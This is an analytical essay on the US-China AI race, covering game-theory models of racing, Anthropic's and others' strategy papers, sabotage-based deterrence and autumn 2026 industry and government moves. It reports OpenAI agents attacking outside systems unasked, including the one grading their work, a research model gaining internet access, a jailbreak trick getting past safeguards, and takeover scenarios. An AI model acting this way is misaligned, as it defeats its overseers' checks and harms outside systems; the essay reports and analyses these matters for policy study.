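|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 careful** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **Country 1 fast** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

With a cost of 40, they are in a trust dilemma:

| | Country 2 careful | Country 2 fast |
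|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 careful** | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| **Country 1 fast** | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

Abraham and colleagues show that the prisoner's dilemma applies whenever

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the temptation to cheat, or how much a country raises its expected reward by going fast while the other is careful. Here it is 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the loss from catastrophe is more than 24, cheating leaves the country worse off.

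Even then, a country should be careful only if it trusts its rival to be careful too. In the second table, a careful country does 16 better than a fast one if its rival is careful (60 instead of 44), but 24 worse if its rival goes fast (−4 instead of 20). It should therefore be careful if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will be. That figure is the temptation divided by the cost, 24 ÷ 40. If the cost were 240, a country would need to be only 10 per cent sure. In the prisoner's dilemma the same calculation gives 240 per cent, so no amount of trust would be enough.

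This is why it matters which game the countries are playing. Inspections can solve a trust dilemma, because a country that knows its rival is being careful has no wish to cheat. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a country that knew this would still have a reason to cheat.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. AGI might arrive in any of them, and each country earns something from its AI in the meantime. Suppose a country can earn 2 more per round by going fast while its rival is careful. With the cost at 40, it will stay careful only if the chance *h* of AGI arriving in a given round satisfies 16*h* > 2(1 − *h*), that is, if *h* is above about 11 per cent. If AGI seems remote, the country will go fast for the extra income. That may be partly why AI companies gave so little attention to slowing down until they thought the danger was close.

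Countries that play the game repeatedly can also threaten to punish cheating by going fast forever. This works only if they can detect cheating, and it works badly if AGI is about to arrive, because there may be no later round in which to punish anyone.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either one races, so once a rival has started, holding back prevents no further harm. This makes racing look more sensible than it probably is. Two rushed programmes are probably more dangerous than one, as they acknowledge, so a country might do some good by being careful alone. They also assume that both governments agree about how large the danger is, but in late 2026 the governments evidently disagree.

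Inspections can help by showing a country that its rival is keeping a promise. They need not also show how far ahead the rival is, and learning that the lead is only three weeks may not help. So inspections don't necessarily conflict with the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous.

### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster.

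Anthropic worries most that dictators could use AI instead of people to watch and punish everyone else. The company points to the surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang as an early version of this. It also expects new models to have military uses within weeks, so the side with the better model could, for example, be first to find and exploit weaknesses in the other side's computers.

The paper also argues that a lead is safer than a close race, in which companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

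Those figures are good evidence about misuse, but much weaker evidence about whether American companies could control a superintelligence, which is a harder problem than refusing to help a criminal. A lead over China also does not slow the race among American companies. The top ones are between a few weeks and two months apart, so they would feel pressure to rush even if China had no AI industry.

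A leader also has to be willing to use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to work on safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes that China would not attack first, that it would then accept American terms or lose a war that did tolerable damage, and that the US government would care about safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares about it.

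Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to succeed if America is far ahead. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith and recommends narrow talks combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. Pressure might make China more willing to bargain, but it might also convince Beijing that safety talks are a way of holding China back. That would make Beijing less likely to believe any American promise to be careful.

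### When the reasons for racing are reasons not to

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. They say there would be little reason to race without these assumptions, but that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

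A Chinese government that expected an American superintelligence to end its independence might attack American data centres, hoping to keep the war limited. If Beijing hadn't yet noticed how important superintelligence was, it would not attack, but then America would have nobody to race against. America could try to keep its project secret, but the enormous data centres and the electricity they need would be hard to hide. Beijing might also hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

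Better security could stop China from stealing the research and erasing America's lead, but China would then have more reason to attack.

A decisive military advantage would also make losing control of the AI more dangerous, since by assumption no army could stop it. Losing control would probably be more likely too. The AI would have to improve extremely quickly to get so far ahead before anyone could respond, and its developers would have little time to check whether safeguards that worked on the last version still worked on the new one. Finally, even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, which would conflict with the goal of defending democracy.

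Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that governments are in a trust dilemma does not quite follow. If superintelligence would be decisive, *c* is higher, but so is *A* − *B*, because winning is worth more and losing is worse. The temptation to cheat could grow as fast as the danger. They answer that governments want to survive rather than dominate, so they gain little from building superintelligence if nobody else is. That may be true of some governments, but it is a strong assumption about one whose stated aim is global AI dominance.

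Their own example shows how a sensible government could end up racing. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if Washington doesn't. If Washington considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, it should build one. Restraint would make sense only if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

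Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such an agreement because they think inspectors would only have to watch the very largest AI projects, and they expect those projects to look quite different from ordinary commercial work. That expectation was more plausible in 2024. The companies now closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and they can move chips between research and serving customers. So inspectors may need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are, and governments dislike that kind of inspection. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms-control treaties are rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheats also tend to expose military secrets.

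Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They stress that America might lose the race, and that the race could cause a war even if nobody planned one. Because countries can't count AI as easily as they can count missiles, both sides might expect to win, and one might enter a crisis not knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

They also worry about the least cautious competitor. Suppose five developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 41 per cent. Sharing safety research would help without requiring much trust, because a country benefits if its rival knows how to control its own AI. This seems the easiest of their proposals to put into practice, although governments may hesitate to share safety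 methods that also make AI more useful.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject both a moratorium and an American project to build superintelligence first. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang formerly ran the data company Scale AI. They oppose a moratorium because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger it, and nobody could check that everyone had stopped. They also argue that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be visible from space, and that China would not wait for it to finish.

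They expect rivals to stop one another instead, by sabotaging the AI project of any country that came close to dominating the others or looked likely to lose control of its AI. Knowing this, no country would try to dominate. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

The sabotage could start quietly, with spies finding out what a developer was doing and hackers or bribed employees then corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, a government could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Burying a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, which would give rivals plenty of time to interfere.

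Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this arrangement more stable by telling one another in advance what would provoke an attack. They also want companies to build large data centres away from cities. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a chatbot service, and AI inspectors might one day do this without revealing the owner's secrets.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails when the prize for coming first is this large, because each side would rather launch an unfinished, unsafe AGI than let the other launch first. The commentary describes a "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology might kill everyone but are even more afraid of losing the race.

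This objection is strongest if a developer could finish before its rivals noticed or managed to stop it. Otherwise their sabotage would end the sprint, as Hendrycks and colleagues intend. The suicide region also depends on each government being nearly certain that the other will launch. In the commentary's example of a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, a country that could trust its rival to hold back would be mad to build it. If both countries built it because neither trusted the other, they would reach the worse outcome of a trust dilemma.

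MAIM has other problems, though. A nuclear threat is tied to an obvious act, such as a launch or an invasion, but AI improves gradually, so it is hard to say which training run would justify an attack. Quiet sabotage is also somewhat at odds with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for no clear reason, which gives saboteurs cover, but sabotage doesn't deter a company that mistakes it for a software bug.

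Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would risk war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think it would be more likely to take that risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. By then it might be too late, so MAIM may work best as an argument for inspections, which could reassure both sides long before either considered a missile strike.

### Who says it is a race?

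All these arguments depend on there being two countries that might want to get there first. Some critics think American companies and their allies largely invented China's part in the race. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

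They also doubt that Washington has consistently acted as if it were in such a race. For example, it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government running a Manhattan Project would be unlikely to do.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, since restrictions on Chinese developers would weaken companies that sell cheap alternatives to its models. But it offers evidence that China is competing. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and it launched major chip programmes years before the American export controls. The Chinese armed forces buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

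This evidence shows competition for chips, customers and military strength. It does not show that anyone is running a crash programme to build superintelligence, or that China would continue one if America stopped. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Ordinary competition is a good reason to invest in defences and better chips. But accepting a serious risk of losing control of AI makes sense, if it ever does, only against a rival that is about to take the same risk. America raced to build the atomic bomb against a programme that Germany had already scaled down, which shows why it is important to check what a rival is actually doing.

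### What the leaders did in autumn 2026

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. This is evidence against the idea that companies talk about China only to avoid restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He says he changed his mind because AI has started to speed up its own development, and because a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including the one grading their work. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

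Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments, because some of this coordination might otherwise be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

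Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work without halting development or giving up America's lead. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average. If American companies lost a year by slowing down, they would fall behind unless Chinese developers also slowed down, either by agreement or because they lacked chips. This is why Amodei wants to keep export controls while America negotiates. China would then be negotiating with a country that was deliberately holding it back.

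By November, Amodei was more specific about his limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he wants American law to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Losing eleven days matters when the top companies can be only weeks apart. But OpenAI was dealing with a specific failure of its own, and it started again without waiting for its competitors to agree to anything.

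On 29 September, during that pause, President Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves room for later laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding", Amodei said it was only a start, and Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

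*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also reports that the accord is voluntary. A company that thinks a rival is cheating can therefore do little except cheat too. Outside evaluators could still make the accord useful if they can tell each company what the others are really doing. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would delay its stock-market flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the same time.

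Governments moved less than the companies did. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. They met again in Washington in September and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, which Amodei describes as a hotline for reporting incidents. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said that the two countries share the risks of AI but will go on competing.

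Trump told reporters on 26 September, as soon as the summit was over, that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared warnings about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes. He also ruled out working with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he was still refusing on 2 October. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*.

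Trump cited America's lead as his reason for not cooperating, which counts against Anthropic's claim that a large lead makes cooperation easier. A lead may make the follower keener to talk, and Xi's appeals are consistent with that. But they are weak evidence of his sincerity, because a follower has the most to gain if everyone slows down. A better test would be whether China let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Whether Trump let Chinese inspectors into America's would similarly test his confidence.

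In the RAND model's terms, Trump acts as if he thinks *c* is close to zero. If he does, he sees a prisoner's dilemma, and better inspections won't change his mind, though a frightening enough accident might. The company leaders seem to think the danger is much greater, but they also have competitors and investors. So far they have accepted outside evaluators, a voluntary accord and an eleven-day pause, none of which required them to let a rival get ahead for long. The hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, which is probably why they could agree on it.
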